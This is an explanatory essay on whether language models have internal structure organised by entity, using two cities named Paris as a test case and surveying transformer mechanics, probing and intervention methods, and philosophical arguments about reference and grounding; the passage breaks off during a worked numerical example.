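# Do language models have their own form of referential organisation, and how can it be tested?

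## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and running the computation again. Readers take the resulting sentences to be about the cities, people, laws and bridges they mention. Philosophers of language and researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks) disagree about whether anything inside the program corresponds to what readers take the sentences to be about. One candidate is referential organisation, meaning internal structure that groups, separates and carries information by the entity it concerns, and that the model uses to produce its output.

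Two cities named Paris make a convenient test case. Suppose a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Given a passage about Paris, Texas, the same model writes about the county court and the drive to Dallas, and does not mention the Louvre. Shared names like this are common. Of the 51,249 place names in the database behind *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 8,745 (17.1%) belong to more than one place, and more than half of the American names recur within the United States.

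### Three explanations for a correct sentence

The most deflationary explanation for why a model's text seems to be about things is that the reader projects the aboutness onto it. Someone who has heard of both cities called Paris will think of the Texan one when they see "Paris" next to "Texas", whatever process produced the words. People do the same with much simpler devices. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) notes that a thermostat can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", although no part of it contains that rule, and warns that just about anything can be interpreted as rule-governed.

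But projection does not explain why the model gets the two cities right, because a reader can find meaning in a false sentence as easily as in a true one. Anyone who thinks the aboutness comes entirely from the reader still has to explain how the model produces its sentences, and the usual explanation is surface association.

Surface association means dependence on which words tend to occur together, with no structure organised by entity. Its simplest form is the n-gram model, which counts sequences of words in a body of text and estimates

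$$P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 \ldots w_n)}{\text{count}(w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})}$$

A program that predicts words from the frequency of word sequences gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is the capital of" because that sequence is frequent. Nothing in the program stands for Paris, France or Paris, Texas. A slightly richer version that also measured which words occur near each other over longer stretches of text would write sensibly about Texas after "Paris, Texas", since "Texas" appears near "Dallas" and "county" far more often than near "Louvre".

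Much of what real models do fits this description. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three simple quantities together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models assigned to words: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability for sequences of up to five words, and its similarity in meaning to the surrounding context.

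That is the strongest case for surface association, but it is weaker for names like Paris. The test sentences contained no capitalised word after the first, and the word under test always came fifth or later, so the models almost never had to predict a proper name. The variance was also measured over all the tested words. The right continuation probably depends on which of two entities the text is about in only a few cases, so a mechanism that mattered only in those cases could fall within the 2% of variance left unexplained. Michaelov and colleagues also cite Nguyen (2024), who found in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* that rules assembled from n-grams could reproduce a model's top prediction in up to 68 to 79% of cases. Nguyen fitted the best rule separately to each prediction, which makes agreement easier to reach.

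A more general problem with the inference is that a statistic can match a model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes a related complaint about the popular phrase "pattern matching", which accurately describes the training objective but not the system that training produced. Similarly, "gravity acting on water" is true of a river but does not explain why its branches run where they do.

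The remaining explanation is that the model has referential organisation. It forms one pattern of numbers when the text is about the French city and a different one when it is about the Texan city, links facts about each city to that city's pattern, and uses the pattern to compute the next word. There is evidence that a model forms at least the separate patterns for another shared name, Georgia. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for the country and the US state in Meta's Llama-2 7B were mixed together at the input and clearly separate eight layers later.

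A story about a woman who moves from Paris, Texas, to Paris, France, helps a little to distinguish referential organisation from surface association. "Texas" and "France" both appear nearby, so when the text later mentions the mayor of her old town, the nearby words favour neither city. A model that organises facts by entity would have what it needs to identify the right one. But association over longer and more intricate patterns might also produce a correct sentence, so a correct sentence rarely shows which process the model used.

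### Why nobody asks this about a book

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026), a physicist at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, approaches the same problem by comparing a model to a book. Rhee notes that a book is only marks on paper or pixels on a screen, and neither perceives nor intends anything. Yet nobody asks whether the book refers to Paris, because readers presume a human author who referred to it. That presumption fails for a model because the program generates a new sentence in response to the input, and no person with perceptions, memories and intentions composed it.

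Readers can attach meaning to a model's output just as they can to a printed page. Rhee asks instead whether the process that produces the output "contains any machine-specific form of referential organization". "Machine-specific" means realised in the model's own numerical form. The term does not imply that this form resembles human perception, memory or intention.

The comparison raises the question but gives no evidence that the answer is yes. A program that picks words at random also produces new sentences that no author composed, and there would be no point in searching it for referential organisation around Paris. The search is reasonable for a language model because people wrote its training text while they visited, governed, mapped and argued about actual cities. Rhee holds that any referential organisation in a model must derive from this human practice, and describes it in terms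 of "referential profiles", structured patterns of use and correction around an expression.

Whether a model understands Paris, or has any conscious experience, is a different question. Rhee compares language models with the software physicists use to compute a material's band structure, roughly the energies its electrons can have. The software outputs numbers and the physicist interprets them. It would be odd to say the software understands the material, but the numbers are still orderly, and one can study that order without asking whether the software understands anything. Kelly likewise cautions that a system with an internal representation of spatial relations does not necessarily understand space. Evidence that a model distinguishes the two cities would not help determine whether it understands them or is conscious.

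### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Paris, Texas is" might become four tokens: "Paris", the comma, "Texas" and "is". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers.

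The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. One comes from attention, the operation that brings in information from other positions: the layer computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions. The other addition comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

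$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Each layer reads from the vector at a token position and changes it only by adding to it, so the vector is a running sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position.

Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a position receives no information from later words. In "Paris, Texas", unless earlier text indicates which Paris is meant, the activations can single out the Texan city only from the token "Texas" onwards. Sakata and colleagues worked around this limit when comparing the activations of names. They fed each sentence to the model twice in a row and took the activation at the second occurrence of the name, when the model had already processed the whole sentence once.

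At the top of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a prediction. It compares that vector $h$ with an output vector $e_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$z_v = \langle h, e_v \rangle + b_v \qquad p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and $b_v$ is a constant for each token. After "Paris is the capital of", the final vector should point in roughly the same direction as the output vector for "France".

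Training sets all the model's parameters. At each position in the training text, it adjusts them slightly to raise the score of the token that came next and lower the scores of all the others, each in proportion to the probability the model had given it. In a sentence that places Paris, Texas, in Lamar County, the score of "Lamar" rises and the score of "France" falls. Nobody programs in the fact that there are two cities. If the model has separate structure for them, that structure arose because it helped with prediction.

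Two tools give access to activations. One is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from them. For the example, a researcher would collect sentences about each city, record the activation at some layer, train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a set of lecture slides, Paperno (2026), a linguist at Utrecht University, warns that a successful probe shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can separate, but not that the model uses it. A researcher who finds Paris in a vector can therefore be projecting, just as a reader who finds Paris in a sentence can be, and the category may be what Rhee calls "a retrospective label imposed by the investigator".

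Researchers can address that worry with an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation during a run to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They might replace an activation in a sentence about the French city with the matching one from a sentence about the Texan city. If the model then writes about Texas, the activation helped determine which city it wrote about. Paperno adds that a random change of the same size should not have this effect, since any large enough change will alter the output somehow.

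### Reference and sense

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it picks out. In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished it from sense, the way an expression presents that thing. His example was the planet Venus, which people knew as both the morning star and the evening star. As Paperno sets out the argument, "the morning star circles the Sun" and "the evening star circles the Sun" must be both true or both false, because the two expressions share a referent. But people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, while "the morning star is the morning star" is uninformative. The two expressions therefore differ in sense.

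The two cities share one name, whereas Frege's case had two descriptions of one referent. Sakata and colleagues call the first situation mention ambiguity, and they call the use of several expressions for one referent mention variability. Paris is also an example of mention variability, since "the capital of France" and "the city where the Louvre stands" refer to the same place. Referential organisation has to handle both. Suppose a text contains the statement that the capital of France has a new mayor, followed later by a question about who governs the city where the Louvre stands. A model with structure organised by entity could carry the fact from one description to the other without applying it to Paris, Texas. But it should still keep the two descriptions distinct, or it would lose the difference between an informative identity statement and an empty one.

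### The symbol grounding problem

Rhee's question descends from the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad stated in 1990. He asked how the symbols that a computer program manipulates by explicit rules, based only on their shapes, could have meanings that belong to the program itself instead of depending on "the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every entry leads to more unfamiliar signs. This is very hard for someone who already has a first language, and Harnad thought it impossible for someone who has none. He proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses through internal copies of sensory input and detectors for the features that distinguish a category. Language models compute with vectors instead of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, but *The Vector Grounding Problem*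 (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a version of Harnad's question applies to those vectors too.

Grounding is a separate question from referential organisation. A model might keep its facts about the two cities correctly organised and use that organisation in every sentence it produced, and a sceptic could still ask what connects the pattern of numbers for each city to the city itself. Harnad proposed that the senses provide the connection. Externalists about reference hold that it comes from the history of a word's use within a community, which a model could inherit from text.

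## Philosophical arguments about whether a model trained on text can refer

The best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; the initials stand for natural language understanding), they define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is roughly what the speaker wants to get across. The marks or sounds themselves are the form. In outline, they argue:

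1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to something other than form, namely the intents of speakers.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can work out the relation between forms and intents from the forms alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected a question about objects the octopus had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult, to expose it.

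*The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like that, so in its version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. The story then no longer makes a testable prediction. All that remains is the intuition that the octopus's messages have meaning for the castaways but none in themselves, which repeats the charge of projection.

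Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume. Its conclusion is about what a system can learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that it does not directly address whether the words the system produces have meaning. The two questions could have different answers if a speaker can use a word that refers while knowing almost nothing about what it refers to.

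The premise that training data contain only forms is disputable too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* objects that the arrangement of words partly mirrors the arrangement of the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. This is a good reason to think that text carries information about the world, but a weaker reason to think that it settles reference. Patterns in text could show that two cities share the name Paris and lie on different continents, but something else would have to connect each pattern to one particular city.

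Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, raise a practical worry about denying that model output has meaning. If "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing until a person interprets it, then the sentence is false only under that person's interpretation, and readers alone must decide what the model got wrong. This consequence is unwelcome for anyone who wants to fact-check a chatbot, but it does not show that any of Bender and Koller's premises is false.

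### Words with a history

Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Linzen, a linguist, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine Luke, who is taking a logic class, sending the same sentence as a text message. Kurt Gödel proved that result, not Giuseppe Peano, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words are more like the ants' trail or Luke's message. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

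Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. When Luke uses Peano's name in a message, the message is still about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases of this kind to argue for externalism, the view that a word's referent depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a thing, and later speakers learn the name from one another in a chain that leads back to that naming. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so the word "beech" refers to beeches when that person uses it.

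Putnam's most famous case is Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like ours. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water, but its chemical composition is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both believe the same things about what they call "water". The word still refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that people on each planet use it for.

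Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models:

1. A word refers because a chain of uses links it to its referent. The person using it needs no contact with the referent and no substantial true beliefs about it.
2. The words in a model's training text belong to such chains.
3. If the model counts as part of the speech community, its own uses continue those chains.
4. So if the model counts as part of the speech community, its words refer, even though it has only ever received text.

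They say that systems like ChatGPT "speak and interact in apparently linguistically ordinary ways", and they call this prima facie evidence that a model is part of the speech community, though they do not claim to have shown that it is. The evidence seems weaker than that. By their own account, the ants' sentence and Luke's are physically alike and differ only in their causes, so ordinary-looking output should not count for much.

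Shared names cause a further difficulty. One chain of uses of "Paris" leads back to the city in France and another to the city in Texas, so the history of the string alone doesn't determine which city a particular "Paris" refers to. With a human speaker, we would normally appeal to what the speaker had in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the same problem for "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could be the fruit or the bird. They suggest that the surrounding words, the probabilities the model gives to words for other birds, or the model's vectors can settle which is meant. The vectors are a candidate because earlier research on the language model BERT found that vectors for the same ambiguous word form separate clusters for separate senses. If the surrounding words are enough, a model with no internal structure for either city could still produce a "Paris" that refers to the one in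 Texas. Otherwise, externalists need some fact about the inside of the model.

To make their conclusion more intuitive, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies, which he learns to use competently. Most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". The case shows that a person could refer without sensory contact. But Izzy has a human brain, and presumably has desires and means something by what he writes, so his case cannot show that a system without those features refers.

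The philosopher Steffen Koch has also used a Kripkean argument to defend the view that language models can refer, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). Critics have concentrated on what Kripke required of a person who picks up a name, which any such argument has to address.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history cannot explain its reference. He rejects what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's causal history is enough to give it its referent, without any contribution from what speakers believe or intend. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism about reference in language models depends on it.

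He relies on a theory of explanation according to which an answer to "why did this happen?" explains why it happened instead of some alternative, by citing a difference between the two. Suppose John develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, while José and Maryan do not. Only John had untreated syphilis. That explains why he and not they developed the condition, even though most people with untreated syphilis never do. Ostertag then argues:

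1. Whatever makes "water" refer to H₂O should explain why it refers to H₂O and not to some other candidate.
2. Such an explanation must cite something that is true of H₂O and false of the other candidate.
3. Water contains oxygen, so every causal chain that leads from the word "water" back to H₂O leads back to oxygen as well.
4. So the history of the word does not explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

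The word's history explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was never any XYZ around. According to Ostertag, the Twin Earth thought experiment makes externalism look complete because it compares H₂O with XYZ, an alternative that is easy to rule out.

Externalists might reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" for H₂O and not for oxygen. Ostertag tries several versions of this deference rule and finds that each needs a further restriction. Oxygen is present whenever chemists encounter water, so the rule has to specify pure samples. Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure, so the rule has to be limited to scientific conversation. Even there, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right subset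 of expert uses, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that naive externalism leaves out.

One could object that we don't need to explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than something else, because an explanation of why it refers to H₂O might be adequate without ruling out every alternative. Ostertag seems right to respond that once everybody knows oxygen has the same causal link to the word, citing that link no longer explains anything.

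But the argument weakens the case for language models less than he suggests. It concerns how "water" got its referent among English speakers, and something must have settled that, whichever theory is correct. The question about a model is whether the word keeps that referent when the model produces it. When Luke picked up "Peano" from a one-sentence article, he did not have to work out whether it named the man or the man's nose, even though the nose was also there whenever someone used the name in Peano's presence. A model may not have to work this out either.

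Ostertag's other point applies to this last link in the chain. Kripke wrote that whoever receives a name must "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person it came from. If that is correct, a model needs this intention as well as causal contact with other people's uses of the name.

### The argument from missing intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) develops this into a general argument:

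1. Words have literal meaning only if whoever or whatever produces them has intentions of the right kind.
2. Language models do not plausibly have such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

The plausibility of the first premise depends on what a speaker has to intend. In the thick version that Mandelkern and Linzen consider, Luke has to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano. This must be wrong, because he would then refer to Gödel rather than Peano. In their thin version, he only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in his community has made it refer to. The intention need not be explicit, since small children use names successfully without having any view about speech communities. The thin version therefore requires only that speakers implicitly represent themselves as part of a community and implicitly intend to use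 words as that community does.

Whether a language model meets even this requirement is undecided. Mandelkern and Linzen note that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and that a model may learn to represent writers' intentions because this helps it predict what they will write next. Baggio and Murphy reply that modelling someone else's intention is different from having one. This seems correct, since a biographer can represent a murderer's intentions in detail without sharing them.

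Training pushes a model, token by token, to use words the way its sources use them. That looks like part of the thin intention, but a system can conform to a rule without intending anything, as Harnad's thermostat does with a rule about 70 degrees. Going further would require a definition of implicit intention that applies to children and could also apply to a machine. If such an intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own, there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has it, but if it is a disposition to adjust one's use of a word to the community's, it can be studied.

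*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion, and there are several ways to resist the argument without attributing intentions to models. Ostertag notes that one could reject Kripke's view that reference depends on deferring to one's community, as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch do. He doubts that they are right, and that it makes sense to say that models have referential intentions, but he accepts that if either were true, no principled barrier to reference would remain. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that models are outside our speech communities, but that their words refer anyway because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible. Lederman and Mahowald also raise what they call the novel reference problem, that inheritance cannot explain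 how a name that a model makes up could refer to anything.

### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy think the whole debate between externalists and their critics starts in the wrong place. They are internalists, who hold that facts about the mind explain how words come to refer. On their view, a word works like an instruction to the systems in the brain that handle thought, planning and reasoning, and people understand each other because those systems are similar enough from one person to the next. Their case against reference in language models has roughly this structure:

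1. Causal histories could explain reference only for a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds.
2. Even for those words, what determines how they refer is the mental systems of the people who use them.
3. Language models lack those systems.
4. So neither language models nor their words refer.

The first premise has plenty of support. The histories of use behind "democracy" and "love" do not lead back to an object that someone could have pointed at and named. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and it is unclear where a language model is. Baggio and Murphy also describe two men, John and James, who are hunting each other. It can be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences described one event in the external world, that event would have to be both skilful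 and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy take this as evidence that the sentences describe how people conceive of the event.

Externalists can exclude all of these words from their claim and still hold it for names. Baggio and Murphy seem to allow this, since they say near the start that the externalist claim "is valid" when restricted to a narrow class of expressions. Later they say that models' words cannot refer at all. Their argument needs the second premise to get from one position to the other, and that is the premise an externalist is least likely to accept.

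They try to strengthen this argument with another case about ants. They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, which becomes as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think this would obviously have no philosophical significance. But an externalist can agree that the ant-trained model refers to nothing, since no chain of uses connects its training data to Peano or to anyone else. The example is a problem only for someone who treats fluent output as evidence of reference, and it strengthens the earlier doubt about doing so.

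Unlike the other claims in this debate, the premise that models lack the necessary systems can be investigated by examining a model's internal states. Baggio and Murphy say that models "patently" lack the capacity to form communicative intent, but they present no such examination in support.

Their positive proposal distinguishes reference from aboutness, the relation between a text and its subject matter. A summary of physics papers written by an AI system would be about electrons, they say, even though the system cannot refer to electrons. They add that suitable internal states would easily explain why models are good at identifying the topics of texts. So an internalist can deny that a model's words refer to Paris and still expect the model to have internal states related to Paris.

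### The vector grounding problem

The accounts so far are about words. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in the version published in February 2026, starts with a model's internal states and then considers the outputs that those states help to produce. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training a model only on text does not prevent its states or its outputs from being about the world. They do not claim that such a model has a mind or understands anything.

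They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing in the world that it represents, such as the word "dog" to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to perceptions and movements, such as what a dog looks like.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is the work that speakers do in conversation to make sure they mean the same thing.
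- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects one representation to another, but does not explain what makes the image represent dogs. Harnad's own solution relied on this kind of link. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees with them that only referential grounding is relevant.

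*The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for referential grounding, which come from a family of theories known as teleosemantics. These theories explain what a state represents by what it has the function of doing. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is what kept past animals with hearts alive. Likewise, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for carrying information about edges. A neuron of this kind that fires when no edge is present has made an error, and the theory can say so. A mere correlation between neuron and edges could be stronger or weaker, but it could not be mistaken. Applied to language models, the argument is:

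1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has been through a process of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.
2. A model's states can carry information about the world through text, because the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world.
3. Some forms of training select states because they carry such information.
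4. So some internal states of language models can refer to things in the world, and so can the outputs they help to produce.

The second premise depends on accepting that indirect contact counts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from other people's words, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. *The Vector Grounding Problem* grants that models differ substantially from biological organisms in relying entirely on such indirect contact.

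Selection is harder to establish. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success at that does not depend on how things are outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the training that follows. Companies that build chatbots usually train them further on human preferences. In a simple case, human judges see two answers to the same question and choose the more truthful one, and training then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Success now depends on how things are outside the text, so an internal state that helps the model give true answers will tend to survive this process because of the information it carries.

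They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough alone for a model to refer. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks where the pieces are, and researchers have found states in such models that encode the position and affect which move they predict next. The argument works best in formally constrained domains like this one. Ordinary text about Paris is much less constrained, so the result may not carry over.

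A weakness of the argument from human preferences is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them believed that Paris, Texas, was the state capital, training would favour internal states that helped the model say so. The function of those states could still be to track the truth, with the judges having misapplied their own standard, or it could equally be to track what judges will approve of. Truth and approval coincide in most cases, so the history of selection does not clearly favour either description.

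Ostertag's question about oxygen arises again here, because a state that carries information about H₂O usually carries information about oxygen too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* dismisses general worries about whether content is determinate as misguided, on the grounds that theories of representation are meant to be explanatory tools for science. That is a bit quick, and the selection condition may supply a better answer. "It boils at 100 degrees" is true of water and false of oxygen, so judges will reward it in answers about water and penalise it in answers about oxygen. A state selected for its part in these answers has a connection to water that it does not have to oxygen. But the judges can only do this because their word "water" already refers to water, so the model's state would still depend on human language for its referent.

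Another objection is that the conditions may be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on a summary of the argument, pointed out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender could accept that such a controller represents, say, temperature in a very modest way, since teleosemantics has always assigned content to simple systems and the claim about language models is meant to be equally modest. But then a model could meet the two conditions without having anything as elaborate as a separate, usable record for each of two cities called Paris.

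Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that what a model's states represent may not correspond to human concepts. A model might track features that are useful for prediction but don't match the categories people use. A researcher who looked only for a state corresponding to "Paris" could then miss those features.

### Inherited reference and internal organisation

Søgaard's 2025 survey, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in the literature. The positions differ on whether meaning belongs to language models generally or only to chatbots trained on feedback, whether it consists in relations between words or in reference, and whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the system. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that reference comes from causes outside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree but add a requirement on its internal states, and they are most confident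 about chatbots trained on feedback. Baggio and Murphy deny that either language models or chatbots refer.

None of these positions settles whether a model has referential organisation, because arguments about the history of a word cannot establish how a model's activations are organised. Twin Earth shows that what a word refers to is a separate question. Suppose one model is trained on everything written on Earth before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and another on the corresponding text from Twin Earth, which contains the same words in the same order. With the same starting parameters and training procedure, the two models would be identical, and every probe and intervention would give the same result in both. Yet if externalism is right, "water" refers to H₂O in the output of one and to XYZ in the output of the other. Experiments on activations therefore cannot establish which liquid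 the word refers to.

Most of the arguments concern inheritance, meaning whether a word's history can give it a referent when a machine produces it. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Ostertag disagree about this, and the argument from missing intentions concerns what else the machine would need. Bender and Koller's argument is about learning, but it bears to some extent on organisation, because states that track places and people would be surprising in a text-trained model if form were no guide to anything beyond itself. Baggio and Murphy's claim about missing mental systems also concerns what is inside the model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* bears on both inheritance and what is inside, because it holds that reference requires a causal link to the world and an internal state that has a function for the model. But even that state need not belong to a structure organised by entity, which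 is the kind of organisation Rhee proposes with referential profiles.

The two questions allow four combinations:

| | Structure organised by entity | No structure organised by entity |
|---|---|---|
| **Words inherit their referents** | A chatbot that keeps the two cities called Paris apart internally, if its uses of "Paris" continue the human chains | A program that counts word sequences in Wikipedia and prints "Paris is the capital of France", if history alone is enough for reference |
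| **Words do not inherit referents** | The same chatbot, if reference requires intentions that it lacks; or a model with identical parameters trained on accidental ant trails, whose separate patterns for "Paris" have no city behind them | A program that picks letters at random and happens to print "Paris" |

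## A proposal for what such organisation would be, and five criteria for testing it

Rhee thinks both sides of the debate about reference oversimplify it. They treat a single link between a word and an object, such as "Napoleon" and Napoleon, as the basic case, and ask whether a language model's words have links like that. He calls this referential atomism. He accepts that it suits names and words like "electron", but thinks it misses most of what happens in connected speech. Students in a physics lesson have to follow quantities, idealisations and contrasts that build up over many sentences, and they couldn't do that by identifying the object each word refers to, one word at a time.

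Rhee's main argument is about how people tell what someone else is referring to. Nobody can inspect the images or memories that "Paris" brings to another person's mind, and these vary a lot, from the Seine to a childhood trip. People judge that a speaker means the French city because the speaker can answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept correction and stay on the subject. Rhee concludes that reference, as it works in communication, consists in this pattern of abilities and not in a private link.

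That moves a bit too quickly from how we find out what someone refers to, to what referring is. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever without the two being the same thing. An externalist could likewise agree with everything he says about the evidence and still hold that a causal chain is what makes the word refer. His description is still useful because it lists things that internal organisation around an entity ought to let a model do.

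### Referential profiles

Rhee calls the pattern a referential profile and defines it as a "structured set of discriminative, inferential, corrective, affective, and pragmatic dispositions" that can direct an expression or a discourse towards an entity, situation, relation or domain. No speaker uses the whole profile at once. For "Paris", the dispositions would include telling the French city from the Texan one, inferring from "she lives in Paris" that she lives in France, treating "Paris is the capital of Germany" as a mistake, and responding differently to nostalgic and frightened passages about the city.

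This account leaves it unclear how many profiles Paris has. By definition, a profile settles what counts as the same object across contexts, which suggests one profile per city. But the account's examples for language models are separate profiles for Paris as a capital, the city of the Louvre, the attacks of 2015, and Paris, Texas. The first three concern the same city. A program that sorted text by topic could separate all four without grouping those three together. Evidence of organisation by entity therefore has to show that the model's activations connect the three French contexts and keep the Texan one apart, not only that they differ between contexts.

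Another difficulty is that two systems can have the same dispositions for different reasons. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs, could reproduce any finite function. A large enough table could correctly answer a long list of questions about both cities without anything inside it grouping the answers by city. Rhee therefore needs a further claim about what happens inside a trained model.

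### From the world to a token's score

He traces a model's output back to the world through a chain of causes:

$$\text{world} \rightarrow \text{human practice} \rightarrow \text{language} \rightarrow D \rightarrow \theta \rightarrow h \rightarrow z_v$$

Some of what people write about the cities they live in or visit becomes part of the training data $D$, which sets the parameters $\theta$. When the model processes a new sentence, the parameters determine the hidden state $h$, which here means the activation from which the model predicts the next token. The hidden state determines the score $z_v$ of each candidate token $v$.

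Rhee calls the conversion of data into parameters relational parameterisation: recurring relations between words and contexts become numerical relations that the model can reuse on new text. He prefers this term to "learning", which he thinks encourages people to imagine something like a human student. To show what a stored relation might look like, he considers a single matrix multiplication inside the network. Each output number $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the input numbers $x_j$, so each weight is also a sensitivity:

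$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j \qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = W_{ij}$$

If the weight $W_{ij}$ is 0.5, raising $x_j$ by 2 raises $y_i$ by 1. On his account, the relation between Paris, "capital" and France is spread across many such weights, many of which also serve other relations. No single weight means "Paris" or "capital". He thinks a relation becomes stable in this form only after it recurs across many different contexts.

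### A worked example

The last steps of the chain are simple enough to work through by hand. The right continuation of "Paris is the capital of" is "France", and the right continuation of "Paris, Texas, is the seat of" is "Lamar", because the Texan city is the seat of Lamar County. A third candidate, "Louvre", is related to the French city but fits neither sentence.

Suppose hidden states contain only two numbers, and the model computes $h = (2,\ 0.5)$ for the French prompt and $h = (0.5,\ 2)$ for the Texan one. Let the output vectors be $(2, 0)$ for "France", $(0, 2)$ for "Lamar" and $(1, 0)$ for "Louvre", and let the constants $b_v$ be zero.

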